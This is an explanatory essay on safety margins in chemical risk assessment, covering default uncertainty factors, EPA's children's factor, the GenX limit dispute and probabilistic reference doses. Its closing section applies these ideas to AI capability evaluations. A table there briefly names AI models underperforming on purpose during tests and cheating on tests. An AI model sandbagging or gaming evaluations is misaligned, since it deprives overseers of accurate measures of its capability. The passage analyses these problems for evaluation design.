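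*Basic concepts of mixture toxicity and relevance for risk evaluation and regulation* (2023) questions whether regulators need to do more, arguing that managing each substance properly can reliably prevent harm from the known kinds of additive effect. This is plausible if real exposures are low. If people take in each of the ten chemicals at a hundredth of its limit, the total is a tenth of one limit. But the commentary also lists reliable data on human exposure as missing, so nobody can say how often exposures are this low.

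Martin and colleagues want a separate factor for mixtures, and the European Union has announced one for its main chemicals law. *Chemical Mixtures in the EU Population* (2022) warns that dividing every limit by the number of chemicals in a mixture would be far too strict, because a few of them usually account for most of the risk. Still, a separate factor seems better than hoping the factor of 100 is large enough to cover mixtures too, since regulators can check whether a separate factor is the right size.

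By the Dutch estimates, the default factor of 100 is larger than most chemicals need but too small for about one in eight. The typical chemical tested in rats needs a total factor of about 16, so dividing by 100 makes its limit six times stricter than necessary. Raising the default to about 210 would cover 95 percent of chemicals, but it would make the typical limit 13 times stricter than necessary. No single number can satisfy both groups of critics while chemicals differ this much and assessors cannot tell which ones need a larger factor.

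### Why regulators keep a default

One critic in the 1970s complained that agreeing on standard factors amounts to admitting that essential information is missing. Dourson and Stara replied that it usually is missing, and regulators have to decide anyway. A default lets regulators decide quickly and lets manufacturers predict the result. Because the factor is the same for everyone, a company cannot bargain it down for its own product, though it can still influence the starting dose by how it designs its studies. A default also puts a company at a disadvantage when data it could supply are missing.

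A default of any size would be quick and predictable, but its coverage determines whether it encourages better data. A manufacturer that pays for a lifetime study replaces a factor of 10 with a real ratio that is usually about 2. It can expect a limit about five times higher, and would get a lower one only about 4 percent of the time. Under EFSA's factor of 2, the same manufacturer would gain little on average and might do worse about half the time, so it has almost no reason to run the study. EFSA says assessors should ask for the missing data where they can. The animal-to-human factor is also a weak incentive when the data come from mice, because better evidence would call for a larger factor about four times in ten. Martin and colleagues conclude that the present defaults are too low to encourage better data.

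Likewise, a default margin for AI models would encourage developers to run missing tests only if it were clearly larger than the margin those tests usually justify.

Letting companies replace a default can also lower the share of remaining cases for which it is large enough. Suppose a default factor of 100 is large enough for 88 of 100 chemicals, and manufacturers have some idea which ones. They pay for studies on 44 of those 88 and get higher limits. The default now applies to the other 56, including all 12 for which it is too small, so it is large enough for only 79 percent of them. A regulator who chose the default by looking at all chemicals would have made it too small for those that still depend on it as a group.

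A default that many countries share is also hard to correct. *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides* records that an EFSA working group on pesticides considered in 2022 whether it had any evidence against the factor of 100, had none, and kept the default. Bennekou and colleagues also kept it, reasoning that changing a number used worldwide would need international agreement. But they recommended, 72 years after Lehman and Fitzhugh proposed the factor, that an international group of experts examine its scientific basis.

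## Replacing a default with specific evidence

An assessor who has data on a particular chemical can replace a default factor with one calculated from that data, called a data-derived factor. But a single study rarely covers everything that a factor of 10 accounts for. It may show how quickly people clear the chemical from their blood, for example, without showing how sensitive their livers are to it. Keeping the full 10 would ignore this evidence, while dropping the factor entirely would also remove protection against differences in sensitivity, which the study didn't measure.

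### Splitting each factor of 10

Toxicologists get around this by splitting each factor in two at the point where the chemical reaches the organ it harms. The part before that point covers toxicokinetics, which is how the body absorbs the chemical, breaks it down and gets rid of it. The part after it covers toxicodynamics, which is what the chemical does to the body. The World Health Organization's *Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factors for Interspecies Differences and Human Variability* (2005) gives each part its own default.

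| Factor | Toxicokinetics | Toxicodynamics | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals to humans | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Differences among humans | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

The 4.0 reflects the fact that rats, for their weight, pump blood through the liver and kidneys about four times as fast as people do, so they generally clear chemicals faster. Renwick, who proposed the scheme in 1993, also thought people varied more in toxicokinetics than in toxicodynamics. A World Health Organization group later decided the data were too limited to justify an uneven split and divided the human factor equally.

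Take the invented chemical again, with a NOAEL of 50 mg/kg/day from a lifetime rat study and a reference dose of 0.5. Researchers give volunteers a tiny, harmless dose and find that, for the same dose per kilogram, people's blood carries 1.5 times as much of the chemical over time as rats' blood does. The 1.5 replaces the 4.0, and the other three numbers stay:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3.16 × 3.16 = about 37.5

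The reference dose rises from 0.5 to about 1.3 mg/kg/day (50 ÷ 37.5). If the researchers had measured 6 instead, the total would be 150 and the reference dose would fall to 0.33. A data-derived factor can be larger than the default, and it can also be smaller than 1 if people's organs receive less of the chemical than the animals' do.

The assessor then has to check the chemical's other effects. Suppose the NOAEL of 50 was for liver damage, and the chemical also harms the kidneys, with a NOAEL of 80. A breakdown product causes the kidney damage, and nobody has measured how much of it reaches human blood, so the kidney effect keeps the full factor of 100, which gives a limit of 0.8. The liver effect used to determine the reference dose, but the new data raised its limit to 1.3, so the reference dose is now the kidney limit of 0.8.

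Data on human variability cover a range of people, so the assessor must also choose a high percentile and divide its value by the average to get a single factor. If the average blood level is 20 units, the 90th percentile is 32 and the 97.5th is 40, the factor is 1.6 or 2.0, depending on the percentile chosen. The World Health Organization calls this choice a policy decision, which may depend on how severe the effect is. It also advises calculating the factor separately for distinct groups, such as people who carry a gene that slows clearance, so that data from a large majority do not hide a sensitive minority.

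Researchers should study the animals at the dose used as the point of departure and people at the much lower doses they would encounter, because a body that clears small amounts quickly may not keep up with large ones. Such data are rare, and most can replace only the factor of 4.0. They are also expensive to collect, so chemicals that make more money are often better understood. If people's exposure is already far below the limit, there is little reason to pay for better data.

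EPA's *Guidance for Applying Quantitative Data to Develop Data-Derived Extrapolation Factors* (2014) follows the same logic and includes worked cases from the agency's files. But EPA splits the animal-to-human factor equally, into two factors of about 3.16. Replacing one of them with the measured 1.5 would leave a total of about 47 and a reference dose of about 1.1, compared with 1.3 under the international scheme. EPA prefers a full computer model of how the chemical moves through the body, if a good one exists. If there is neither a model nor a data-derived factor, it corrects for body size where it can and otherwise uses the default.

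### How good the evidence has to be

An agency that decides case by case whether evidence is good enough can end up bargaining with whoever submitted it. In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, recommended that agencies write down in advance the assumption they would make for each common gap in knowledge, while leaving room to depart from it. In 1994 it advised the EPA to identify its default assumptions, explain them, and state what evidence would justify departing from one.

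The 1994 committee could not agree on how strong that evidence should be. One side thought EPA should keep a protective default until experts generally agreed that it was no longer plausible. The other thought the agency should use whichever assumption the science best supported. The two sides differ on whether it is worse to remove protection too early or to ignore good evidence, and more data on a chemical would not settle that.

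EPA moved toward the second view. Under its 2005 cancer guidelines, assessors analyse all the data first and use a default only for the gaps that remain. This uses more of the evidence but weakens the default, because a company with some data can always argue that there is no gap. In 2009 the Council recommended replacing a default only when the evidence for the alternative is "clearly superior", and again asked EPA to set its standards in advance. It also pointed out that agencies have unstated defaults. For example, regulators often treat an untested chemical as if it posed no risk.

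### The extra factor for children

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires an extra tenfold safety margin for children unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. In 2002 EPA described this as a presumption in favour of the extra margin.

EPA has usually dropped the children's health safety factor. Naidenko's *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (2020) collects earlier counts by Consumers Union, the National Research Council and the Government Accountability Office, and adds a new one. The Regulatory Review's *EPA, Pesticides, and Children's Health* summarises a more recent count by the legal scholars Watnick and Beaumont.

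| Count | Decisions examined | Full tenfold factor applied |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers Union, 2001 | 82 on organophosphate insecticides | 16% |
| National Research Council, 2006 | 59 pesticides | 8% |
| GAO, 2013 | Decisions from 1996 to 2012 | 22% |
| Naidenko, 2020 | 41 other pesticides, long-term exposure in food | 7% |
| Watnick and Beaumont | Over 700, from 2006 to 2024 | 15% |

Few of the remaining decisions were compromises. In the 2006 count, EPA used a factor of 1, which means no extra protection, for 48 of the 59 pesticides. In Naidenko's count, it used a factor of 1 for 36 of 41 and a factor of 3 for two.

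These figures do not prove that EPA broke the law. Pesticide makers have to submit many animal studies, so reliable data may exist more often for pesticides than for most chemicals. Naidenko also works for the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for stricter limits. But EPA's stated reasons for keeping the factor suggest that it added even less protection than the counts imply. Most of those reasons were ordinary gaps in the data, such as a missing study or a point of departure at which animals were already affected. The usual factors already cover those gaps, so in such cases the children's factor may have replaced them without adding protection.

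EPA's decision on pyrethroids, a large group of insecticides, is closer to what the law seems to intend. The agency had split the children's factor in the same way as the others. In 2010, it reduced the toxicodynamic part to 1 but kept a factor of 3 in case children's bodies handled the chemicals differently. In 2019, after reviewing new data that it considered strong evidence against such a difference, EPA reduced that part to 1 as well.

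Other decisions are harder to follow. EPA scientists recommended a factor of 10 for the fungicide tebuconazole in 1998, but ten years later the agency used 3, citing an unpublished analysis. In 2015 it proposed a factor of 10 for organophosphates as a group, and Naidenko found that the agency kept that factor in its latest reviews of 11 of them. The exception was chlorpyrifos, the most heavily used. EPA returned its factor to 1 in 2017, in a document rejecting a public petition.

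Courts can make EPA explain its decisions. In *Natural Res. Def. Council v. EPA* (2011), an appeals court partly overturned EPA's decision on the insecticide dichlorvos because the agency had not explained why it left out the children's factor for some kinds of exposure. EPA reconsidered, and the next year its *Dichlorvos (DDVP); Order Denying NRDC's Objections on Remand* again rejected the environmental group's objections. According to Watnick and Beaumont, courts have upheld EPA's technical judgements in most such cases. The Act puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a smaller factor, but EPA decides whether they have met it, and the word "reliable" gives the agency a lot of discretion.

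### The GenX dispute

GenX (HFPO-DA) is a chemical that the American company Chemours uses to make fluoropolymers, which are plastics such as Teflon. Researchers have found it in North Carolina's Cape Fear River and in drinking water taken from the river. EPA published a draft limit in 2018 and a final one in 2021. The consulting firm ToxStrategies published two much higher limits, in *Development of an oral reference dose for the perfluorinated compound GenX* (Thompson, Fitch and colleagues, 2019) and *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* (Thompson, Heintz and colleagues, 2026).

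In the table, the starting dose is the animal point of departure after correction for body size.

| Assessment | Effect used | Starting dose (mg/kg/day) | Combined factor | Limit (mg/kg/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA draft, 2018 | Liver damage in mice, about 90 days | 0.023 | 300 | 0.00008 |
| ToxStrategies, 2019 | Liver damage in rats, two years | 1.6 | 100 | 0.02 |
| EPA final, 2021 | Several kinds of liver damage in mice, short study | 0.01 | 3,000 | 0.000003 |
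| ToxStrategies, 2026 | Loss of sperm-forming cells in mice, 18 months | 0.029 | 30 | 0.001 |

The 2019 paper also calculated a limit of 0.01 by a probabilistic method, and recommended that one.

In 2018 and 2019 the two sides disagreed mainly about the starting dose. The consultants' starting dose was 70 times EPA's, while their combined factor was only three times smaller. They chose the rat study because it lasted a lifetime, and argued that the mouse results were a poor guide to effects in people. North Carolina officials had already cut their own proposed limit from 0.01 to 0.0001, mainly because they switched from the long rat study to a 28-day mouse study, which also required an extra factor of 10.

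By 2026 both sides were using mouse studies. Their starting doses differed only threefold, but their limits differed about 300-fold. Two factors account for the remaining 100-fold. EPA had divided by 10 because its mouse study was short and by another 10 because important studies were missing. In the 2018 draft, each factor had been 3. Thompson and colleagues set both to 1.

They have a good case on study length, because an 18-month mouse study now exists and assessors no longer have to guess what longer exposure would do. Across mouse studies lasting 4 to 80 weeks, the point of departure for enlarged liver cells, the most sensitive change in the liver, stayed near 0.1 mg/kg/day. Longer exposure may matter a little. At that dose, 1 of 18 males had enlarged liver cells after nine months, compared with 9 of 43 after eighteen months, significantly more than among undosed mice. There was no increase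 at half that dose, so a factor of about 2 would cover the difference.

The factor for missing studies is harder to judge. EPA raised it from 3 to 10 between the draft and the final limit, citing concern about effects on reproduction and development, even though more studies had become available. Thompson and colleagues complain that the agency has no clear guidance on this factor, and the increase supports that complaint. But GenX still lacks a two-generation reproduction study. Thompson and colleagues argue that such a study would reveal little because any effects would probably come from changes in the mouse liver. Under the rule of thumb that EPA's reviewers described in 2002, a factor of 3 would still often apply when such a study is missing.

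Much of the 2026 paper concerns whether liver damage in mice is relevant to people. GenX activates PPARα, a receptor that makes rodent livers grow and can lead to tumours, while human livers respond much less. In 2021 EPA accepted that this might explain the damage, but noted that nobody had tested GenX in mice bred without the receptor. Researchers have since done so, and the liver effects disappeared or weakened. This is strong evidence, and EPA had said in advance which experiment was missing, much as the National Research Council advised.

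The answer makes little difference to the limit. If assessors counted the liver damage in the 18-month study as relevant to people and kept the usual factors of 3 for species and 10 for human variability, the limit would be about 0.0003. Adding a factor of 3 for the missing reproduction study to the consultants' own calculation gives about the same limit. The lowest of the consultants' candidate limits is also about 0.0003. It was based on reduced blood fats in female mouse pups, and they set it aside in favour of more precise data from males. Even if an assessor used the result for female pups and added factors of 3 for both species differences and the missing study, the limit would be about 0.00003, ten times EPA's. If the 18-month study is sound, EPA's limit is probably stricter than its own method now requires, while 0.001 depends on several choices that all raise the number.

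The consultants also used a data-derived factor that went against their client's interest. Female rats clear GenX about ten times faster than males, so a dose that is safe for female rats could be too high for people. For effects in female rats, the paper therefore replaced the usual body-size correction of 4 with a factor of 10, and kept the factor of 3 for toxicodynamics. Its own calculation from estimates of GenX's half-life in human blood had suggested a larger correction of about 31, but the paper called the exact value uncertain because the data were limited. EPA had found the human data insufficient, and its 2014 guidance rules out using half-lives for this purpose.

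Chemours has an obvious interest in a higher limit. It funded the 2019 paper and reviewed a draft, though according to the paper it did not control the conclusions. The main new evidence in 2026 was the 18-month mouse study, which Chemours itself had reported in 2024. That study counted against the company, because it was a large part of why the consultants lowered their limit tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001. By their own later figures, the limit they proposed in 2019 was too high. In 2018, EPA had cited the lack of a long mouse study as one reason for its factor of 3.

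The 2019 paper derived a drinking water goal of 70 parts per billion. In 2024 EPA used its 2021 limit to set a national drinking water standard of 10 parts per trillion, which is 7,000 times stricter. In May 2025 the agency announced that it planned to rescind and reconsider the standard, saying the rule had not followed the procedure required by law. That objection did not concern GenX's toxicity, and in April 2026 Thompson and colleagues were still asking EPA to revise the 2021 limit.

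A company with a stake in the result can influence it without falsifying anything, by choosing which gaps in the evidence to fill. EPA judges the evidence but does not pay to clean the water, whereas an AI developer revising its own safety policy both judges the evidence and has a stake in the outcome. If EPA had promised in 2021 to replace its factor for short studies with whatever ratio a long mouse study showed, the new results would have settled that part of the dispute, whoever paid for them. To make a similar promise about the factor for missing studies, EPA would first have had to list which studies it wanted and how much each would change the factor.

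## Calculating the margin as a probability distribution

EPA's factor of 3,000 for GenX was the product of four smaller ones. Assessors intend each factor to be large enough for most chemicals. Multiplying such factors usually gives a result that is more cautious than any one of them, but assessors can't tell from the factors alone how cautious it is. Since the 1990s, some toxicologists have worked on replacing each factor with a probability distribution and combining the distributions.

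### How caution compounds

Suppose an assessor has to allow for two unknown differences. Data on past chemicals suggest that the right factor for each difference is as likely to be below 1 as above it, and has a 5 percent chance of being above 10. Suppose also that each factor follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each factor then also has a 5 percent chance of being below 1/10.

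A cautious assessor uses a factor of 10 for each difference and divides by 100. But a chemical rarely needs the full 10 for both. If the two differences are independent, the right combined factor exceeds 100 only about 1 percent of the time. A factor of 26 would have given the assessor the intended 95 percent confidence.

The 26 comes from combining the errors on a logarithmic scale, where 10 times the median is one unit above it. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined size grows only with the square root of their number. Two one-unit errors combine to √2, or about 1.41 units, and 10 to the power of 1.41 is about 26. Each additional uncertain factor widens the gap between this combined margin and the product of the separate margins.

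| Number of factors | Plain product | Factor needed for 95% confidence | Confidence the plain product gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 99% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 99.95% |

This only works if the differences are independent. If a chemical that is bad in one respect is always equally bad in the other, the differences never offset each other, and the factor needed for 95 percent confidence is exactly 100. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 54.

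Multiplying factors also adds little caution if the factors themselves are not cautious, as with the animal-to-human factor for mice. Two equally uncertain factors that each cover 60 percent of cases would together cover only about 64 percent.

The World Health Organization's *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2017) points out that the level of caution depends on how many factors an assessment happens to need.

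### From rats to the most sensitive people

Chiu and Slob developed their framework alongside the WHO guidance. It follows the same order as a traditional assessment, but at each step the assessor carries forward a range of possible doses, with a probability for each, instead of a single dose:

target human dose = animal dose ÷ (body size × other species differences × study limitations × human variability)

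One example is a lifetime study in which a chemical changed the body weight of rats. The assessor first estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that the benchmark dose for a 5 percent change in weight is between 5.6 and 11 mg/kg/day.

The second step converts this into the dose that would have the same effect on the median person, who is more sensitive than half the population and less sensitive than the other half. The assessor divides by a factor for body size, which is fairly well known, and by another for any other differences between rats and people. The second factor has a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of about 3. If the study were too short, the assessor would add a distribution for that too. The range for the median person is 0.53 to 5.5 mg/kg/day, which is tenfold, up from twofold in the first step.

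The third step goes from the median person to a sensitive one. This is harder because people differ in sensitivity, and the assessor doesn't know by how much for this chemical. For a typical chemical in WHO's data, one standard deviation among people is a 2.1-fold change in dose. The most sensitive 1 percent of people are at least 2.33 standard deviations below the median, so protecting everyone else takes a factor of 2.1 to the power of 2.33, or about 5.7. For a chemical with more human variability than 19 out of 20 others, the factor is 42. By the same distribution, the traditional factor of 10 protects 99 percent of people for only about 73 percent of chemicals.

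After this step, the range for the rat example is 0.031 to 1.4 mg/kg/day, a 45-fold difference. A regulator who wants 95 percent confidence sets the limit at the bottom of the range, 0.031. The traditional method divides the lower confidence limit on the animal dose, 5.6, by 100 to get 0.056, which is almost twice as high and therefore gives less than 95 percent confidence.

An assessor with no data specific to a chemical can use default distributions, which WHO based on past chemicals. The table gives each distribution's median and its spread, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median.

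| Gap | Median | Spread | Traditional factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAEL used instead of a benchmark dose | 1/3 | 4.7 | None |
| 90-day study instead of a lifetime study | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Body size, rat to human | 4.5 | 1.2 | 10, together with the next row |
| Other differences between species | 1 | 3 | – |
| Human variability, protecting 99% of people | 9.7 | 4.3 | 10 |
| Human variability, protecting 99.9% of people | 20 | 7.0 | 10 |

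The first row is for effects measured on a continuous scale, such as body weight. Its median is below 1 because the benchmark dose is typically about three times the NOAEL. The 9.7 for human variability is higher than the 5.7 above because WHO's simplified method uses a lognormal curve that matches the real distribution at the 5th and 95th percentiles but not in the middle. This makes the central estimate of the human dose too low but affects the limit much less.

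### Three choices that the old definition left out

A traditional reference dose is a dose without "appreciable risk." To calculate a limit from a distribution, a regulator has to replace that phrase with three numbers: the size of the effect, the share of people who may experience it, and the desired level of confidence. Chiu and Slob call the first two M and I. For example, a regulator might want 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 percent of people (I) will lose 5 percent or more of their red blood cells (M).

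Ideally, the size of the effect should be the smallest that harms someone, but toxicologists often don't know what that is, and it can differ from person to person. A 5 percent loss of red blood cells may not matter to a healthy person but can harm someone who is already anaemic. The usual figure of 5 percent was chosen partly for administrative reasons. According to Chiu and Slob, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommended it in 2009 so that switching from NOAELs to benchmark doses would not systematically change exposure limits.

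The published examples mostly set the share of people affected at 1 percent. In a country of 100 million, that is a million people, so a regulator might well want a smaller share if the effect is serious. But estimates for smaller shares depend more on assumptions that nobody can check.

Chiu and Slob show this with stomach tumours in mice. Each animal may have its own threshold dose, above which it will get a tumour, or a higher dose may raise every animal's chance of getting one, with chance determining which animals do. A single experiment can't distinguish between the two. If the regulator accepts tumours in 1 percent of people, the two assumptions give limits of 0.011 and 0.0062 mg/kg/day, less than twofold apart. At 1 person in 10,000, the limits are 0.0013 and 0.00018 mg/kg/day, a sevenfold difference.

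Confidence is easy to confuse with the share of people protected. If a limit is meant to leave no more than 1 percent of people unprotected, 95 percent confidence means there is a 5 percent chance that the limit is too high to protect the other 99 percent, not that 5 percent of people are at risk.

Toxicologists can't settle any of these three choices by themselves, because the right choice depends on how bad the effect is and what it would cost to prevent. WHO leaves the choices to the officials who manage the risk. The traditional method involves the same choices but doesn't require anyone to state them.

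### Combining the spreads

If all the distributions are lognormal and independent, an assessor can combine them on a calculator. The medians multiply and divide like ordinary factors. The spreads combine by squaring their logarithms and adding them:

(log of total spread)² = sum of (log of each spread)²

In WHO's example, a rat study gives a benchmark dose with a median of 300 mg/kg/day and a spread of 3, so its lower limit is 100. The median human dose is 300 ÷ (4.5 × 1 × 9.7), or 6.9 mg/kg/day. The spreads of 3, 1.22, 3 and 4.32 give a combined spread of 8.5. Dividing 6.9 by 8.5 gives a limit of 0.81 mg/kg/day, which protects 99 percent of people with 95 percent confidence.

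WHO also published a free spreadsheet that does this calculation, called APROBA (short for "approximate probabilistic analysis"). The full version of the method works even if the distributions aren't lognormal or independent. It draws a random value from each distribution, calculates the human dose, and repeats this many times. Chiu and Slob used ten million draws.

An assessor who instead took the cautious end of every distribution would divide 100 by 5.49, 3 and 41.9, a combined factor of 690, and get 0.14 mg/kg/day. That limit is almost six times stricter and gives about 99.8 percent confidence by the lognormal calculation. The traditional method divides 100 by 100 to get 1 mg/kg/day, with about 93 percent confidence. Both groups of critics of the traditional factors are therefore partly right, since the individual factors are smaller than a cautious assessor would choose, but multiplying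 them adds caution. In this example the two errors nearly cancel.

They stop cancelling when the data have more gaps. If the rat study had lasted only 90 days, the traditional limit would fall tenfold, from 1 to 0.1, but the probabilistic limit would fall only threefold, from 0.81 to 0.27, because the average correction is 2 and the extra uncertainty adds a further factor of about 1.5. The traditional limit would give about 99 percent confidence instead of 93 percent, even though no regulator had chosen to be more cautious.

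A more accurate margin also gives manufacturers less reason to run the missing study. If a lifetime study showed the typical twofold difference, the probabilistic limit would rise only from 0.27 to about 0.4, whereas the traditional limit would rise fivefold. A regulator who wants the margin to encourage testing would have to add that incentive deliberately, for instance by requiring higher confidence while the study is missing.

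The squared logarithms also show which data would help most. In WHO's example, human variability contributes 47 percent of the total, the animal dose and the other species differences contribute 26 percent each, and body size contributes about 1 percent. Even a perfect animal study that confirmed the median of 300 would raise the limit only from 0.81 to about 1.1. The rule works for any independent quantities that are multiplied together, including those in an AI evaluation.

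### A dry-cleaning solvent

*Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* (Nielsen, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to perchloroethylene, a solvent used in dry cleaning. The data came from a 1995 study of 65 dry-cleaning workers in the Detroit area. The least exposed group breathed air with 11.2 parts per million (ppm) of the solvent, and the middle group 23.2 ppm. On a test of visual memory, the middle group scored 6 percent lower on average.

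The difference in exposure was 12 ppm during working hours, equivalent to 4.3 ppm of continuous exposure. Nielsen and colleagues assumed the effect was proportional to exposure and scaled the 4.3 ppm down to 3.6 ppm for a 5 percent loss. The most exposed group's results gave the same figure. The lower confidence limit was 1.9 ppm, so the spread was 1.89 (3.6 divided by 1.9).

Because the data came from people, the only other factor needed was human variability:

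3.6 ÷ 9.7 = 0.37 ppm

The spreads of 1.89 and 4.3 combine to about 4.9, and dividing 0.37 ppm by 4.9 gives about 0.08 ppm. With 95 percent confidence, at most 1 person in 100 who breathed this concentration all the time would lose 5 percent or more on the memory test. Protecting all but 1 person in 1,000 would require a limit of 0.02 ppm. Raising the confidence to 99 percent while keeping the share at 1 in 100 would require a limit of about 0.04 ppm.

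Nielsen and colleagues also did the calculation in a more conventional way, treating 4.3 ppm as a LOAEL and using general distributions to derive a benchmark dose from it. This gave 0.01 ppm for 1 person in 100. Both calculations used the same workers and test scores. The limit was much lower this time because the general distributions allowed for many possible relationships between dose and effect, while the workers' scores had already shown roughly what the relationship was.

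Nielsen and colleagues estimate that at EPA's official limit of 0.0059 ppm, between 0.3 and 1.5 people in 1,000 could lose 5 percent on the memory test, depending on the calculation. EPA's estimate of the cancer risk at the same exposure is 1 in 100,000, about a hundred times lower. A traditional limit alone doesn't allow this comparison. But cancer is much worse than a slightly lower memory score, so the memory effect isn't necessarily the bigger problem.

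The study had no unexposed group, and even the least exposed workers may have had some memory loss. The workers were also all adults, and later research has linked exposure before birth and in early childhood to other lasting effects on the brain, so a limit based on these workers may not protect children.

### What existing limits allow

In *Beyond the RfD*, Chiu, Axelrad and colleagues (2018) applied an automated version of the method to 1,464 existing reference doses for 608 chemicals. The traditional limits were generally within a factor of ten of the probabilistic ones, which were calculated for 1 percent of people at 95 percent confidence. The largest source of uncertainty was the lack of benchmark doses, since many of the older limits were based on NOAELs or LOAELs. Human variability was the second largest.

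At the official limit, the upper confidence bound on the share of people affected was often several percent. Nielsen and colleagues summarise the same results somewhat more favourably. They put the share between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for most limits, with extremes of less than 1 in 10,000 and as much as 62 percent. The effects ranged from small changes in blood chemistry to death, so the same percentage can be trivial for one chemical and unacceptable for another.

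These are upper bounds, and the real shares are probably much lower. At the limit of 0.81 in WHO's rat example, the upper bound is 1 percent of people. If every input took its median value, the same exposure would affect far fewer than one person in a million. The expected harm depends on the average share over all the possibilities, which is at least 1 in 2,000 because there is a 5 percent chance that the share is above 1 percent. The town deciding whether to buy a $50 million water filter would need this average, because the upper bound would exaggerate the filter's benefit and the median would make it look useless.

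Some official limits are much more cautious than the usual 95 percent confidence level requires. *Application of qualitative and quantitative uncertainty assessment tools* compares the official limit for the dioxin TCDD, 0.7 picograms per kilogram a day, with eight probability distributions for what the limit should be. The official limit is at or below the 0.5th percentile of all eight, which corresponds to at least 99.5 percent confidence. That much caution may be reasonable for dioxin, but nobody could tell from the official limit alone that regulators had chosen it.

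### How far to trust the numbers

The default distributions are based on data from other chemicals. WHO's figures for human variability come mainly from drug trials, and drugs may behave differently from pollutants. Many of those trials were in healthy adults, so the figures probably leave out many of the most sensitive people and understate variability. Measurement error has the opposite effect, because it makes the volunteers look more different from one another than they really are. WHO does not know which effect is larger.

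Chiu and Slob reply that the traditional factors have the same problem, because they must also substitute for missing data, and that most of them rest largely on convention. This is a good argument for preferring the distributions to the old factors, but it doesn't show that the resulting limits are correct. If people's sensitivities varied by about a quarter more on the logarithmic scale than WHO assumes, the solvent limit would fall from 0.08 to about 0.03 ppm. An assessor can at least do that calculation and publish both limits.

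Assuming independence is a fairly small problem. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) warns that links between sources of uncertainty can greatly change the overall result. WHO considers the assumption reasonable for its default distributions and the resulting error negligible. That may understate the error, because if the body clears a chemical with a single enzyme, for example, its clearance could plausibly vary a lot both between species and between people. In WHO's rat example, a correlation of 0.5 between those two factors would lower the limit from 0.81 to about 0.57, and a perfect correlation would lower it to about 0.42, roughly half the original limit. An assessor should therefore check for correlation.

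A more serious concern is that a calculated confidence of 95 percent covers only the uncertainties that the assessor included. With only one animal study, for instance, the assessor can't see how much results vary between laboratories, so this uncertainty is easy to leave out when it is largest. The calculation can also err toward caution. Assessors usually start from the study that found harm at the lowest dose, and the more studies there are, the lower that dose is likely to be. Chiu and Slob say they have no good solution to this, and that a probabilistic limit may therefore be more cautious than it looks.

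WHO recommends putting even rough numbers on such uncertainties, because leaving one out amounts to assuming it is zero. Where that isn't possible, the assessor can repeat the calculation with several different guesses. Benford and colleagues add that the final probability then depends on what the assessor assumed about the parts left out, and that the assessor should report this dependence.

In the GenX dispute, using probabilities could not resolve a disagreement about what belonged in the calculation. Thompson and colleagues put their 2026 data into APROBA and got a limit of 0.0005 mg/kg/day, which was half the conventional limit they proposed but still more than 100 times EPA's. The inputs covered the animal dose, body size, other species differences and human variability, but the consultants again included nothing for the missing reproduction study.

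The method is also easier to get wrong than dividing by 100. A calculation error in the main case study of WHO's first edition exaggerated the difference between the traditional and probabilistic results. WHO corrected the error in the second edition.

### Who uses it

Researchers have taken up the method faster than regulators. Aurisano, Jolliet and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Points of Departure and Reference Doses*, calculated limits for 10,145 chemicals, while Chiu and colleagues found official limits for 608. *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses* reuses the calculated limits for preliminary hazard assessments. Limits calculated this way suit that purpose because they all have the same level of confidence.

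WHO published the guidance and the spreadsheet, but this does not commit any government to using them. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, wrote the first draft with EPA staff and also produces PROAST, a program for the first step of the calculation. EFSA has required some analysis of uncertainty in all its scientific assessments since 2018. Benford and colleagues explain that EFSA prefers probabilities and wants assessors to work out how much uncertainty their cautious defaults cover, but does not prescribe a method. EFSA's 2026 guidance on default values kept the factor of 100.

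EPA helped pay for WHO's guidance, and some EPA scientists have tried the method in a case study of acrolein, a toxic gas. But in 2026 Thompson and colleagues reported that the agency had "yet to codify" a probabilistic approach. They had recommended a probabilistic limit for GenX in 2019 partly because they expected EPA to start using such methods. A 2023 consensus statement, *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions*, recommends replacing traditional reference doses with limits tied to a stated risk.

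Nielsen and colleagues report that most assessors still use the traditional method, and they recommend more training. But they also say that the simplified version needs no more skill or data than a traditional limit, so training can't be the whole answer. A more likely obstacle is that officials would have to say how much risk they accept. An agency would have to justify much more if it said it was 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of people would lose some of their memory than if it called the same exposure safe.

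## What a capability evaluation leaves uncertain

AI developers extrapolate from test results, such as how often a model broke into a simulated company network, much as toxicologists extrapolate from a dose that did little or no harm to animals. The tests differ from real attacks in several ways, some of which make the results overstate what attackers could do with the model, while others make them understate it.

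| Gap | Effect on the estimate | Nearest equivalent in toxicology |
|---|---|---|
| Few trials | Either way, though testers easily miss rare successes | Few animals in each group |
| Weak prompting, tools or computing budget | Model looks safer than it is | Study too short |
| Underperforming during the test | Model looks safer | None |
| Cheating on the test | Model looks more dangerous | None |
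| Stand-in tasks | Model usually looks more dangerous | Animals instead of people |
| Attackers who vary in skill | Either way | Human variability |
| New tools or training after release | Model looks safer | None |

An AI model may show less capability in testing than it has, or become more capable after release. Toxicologists never needed default factors for such problems, because rats don't hide their symptoms and chemicals don't become more toxic after approval. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to build margins of safety into their thresholds because risk estimates are so uncertain. The right size for such a margin depends on the size of each gap, and researchers have measured some of the gaps much better than others.

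### Few trials

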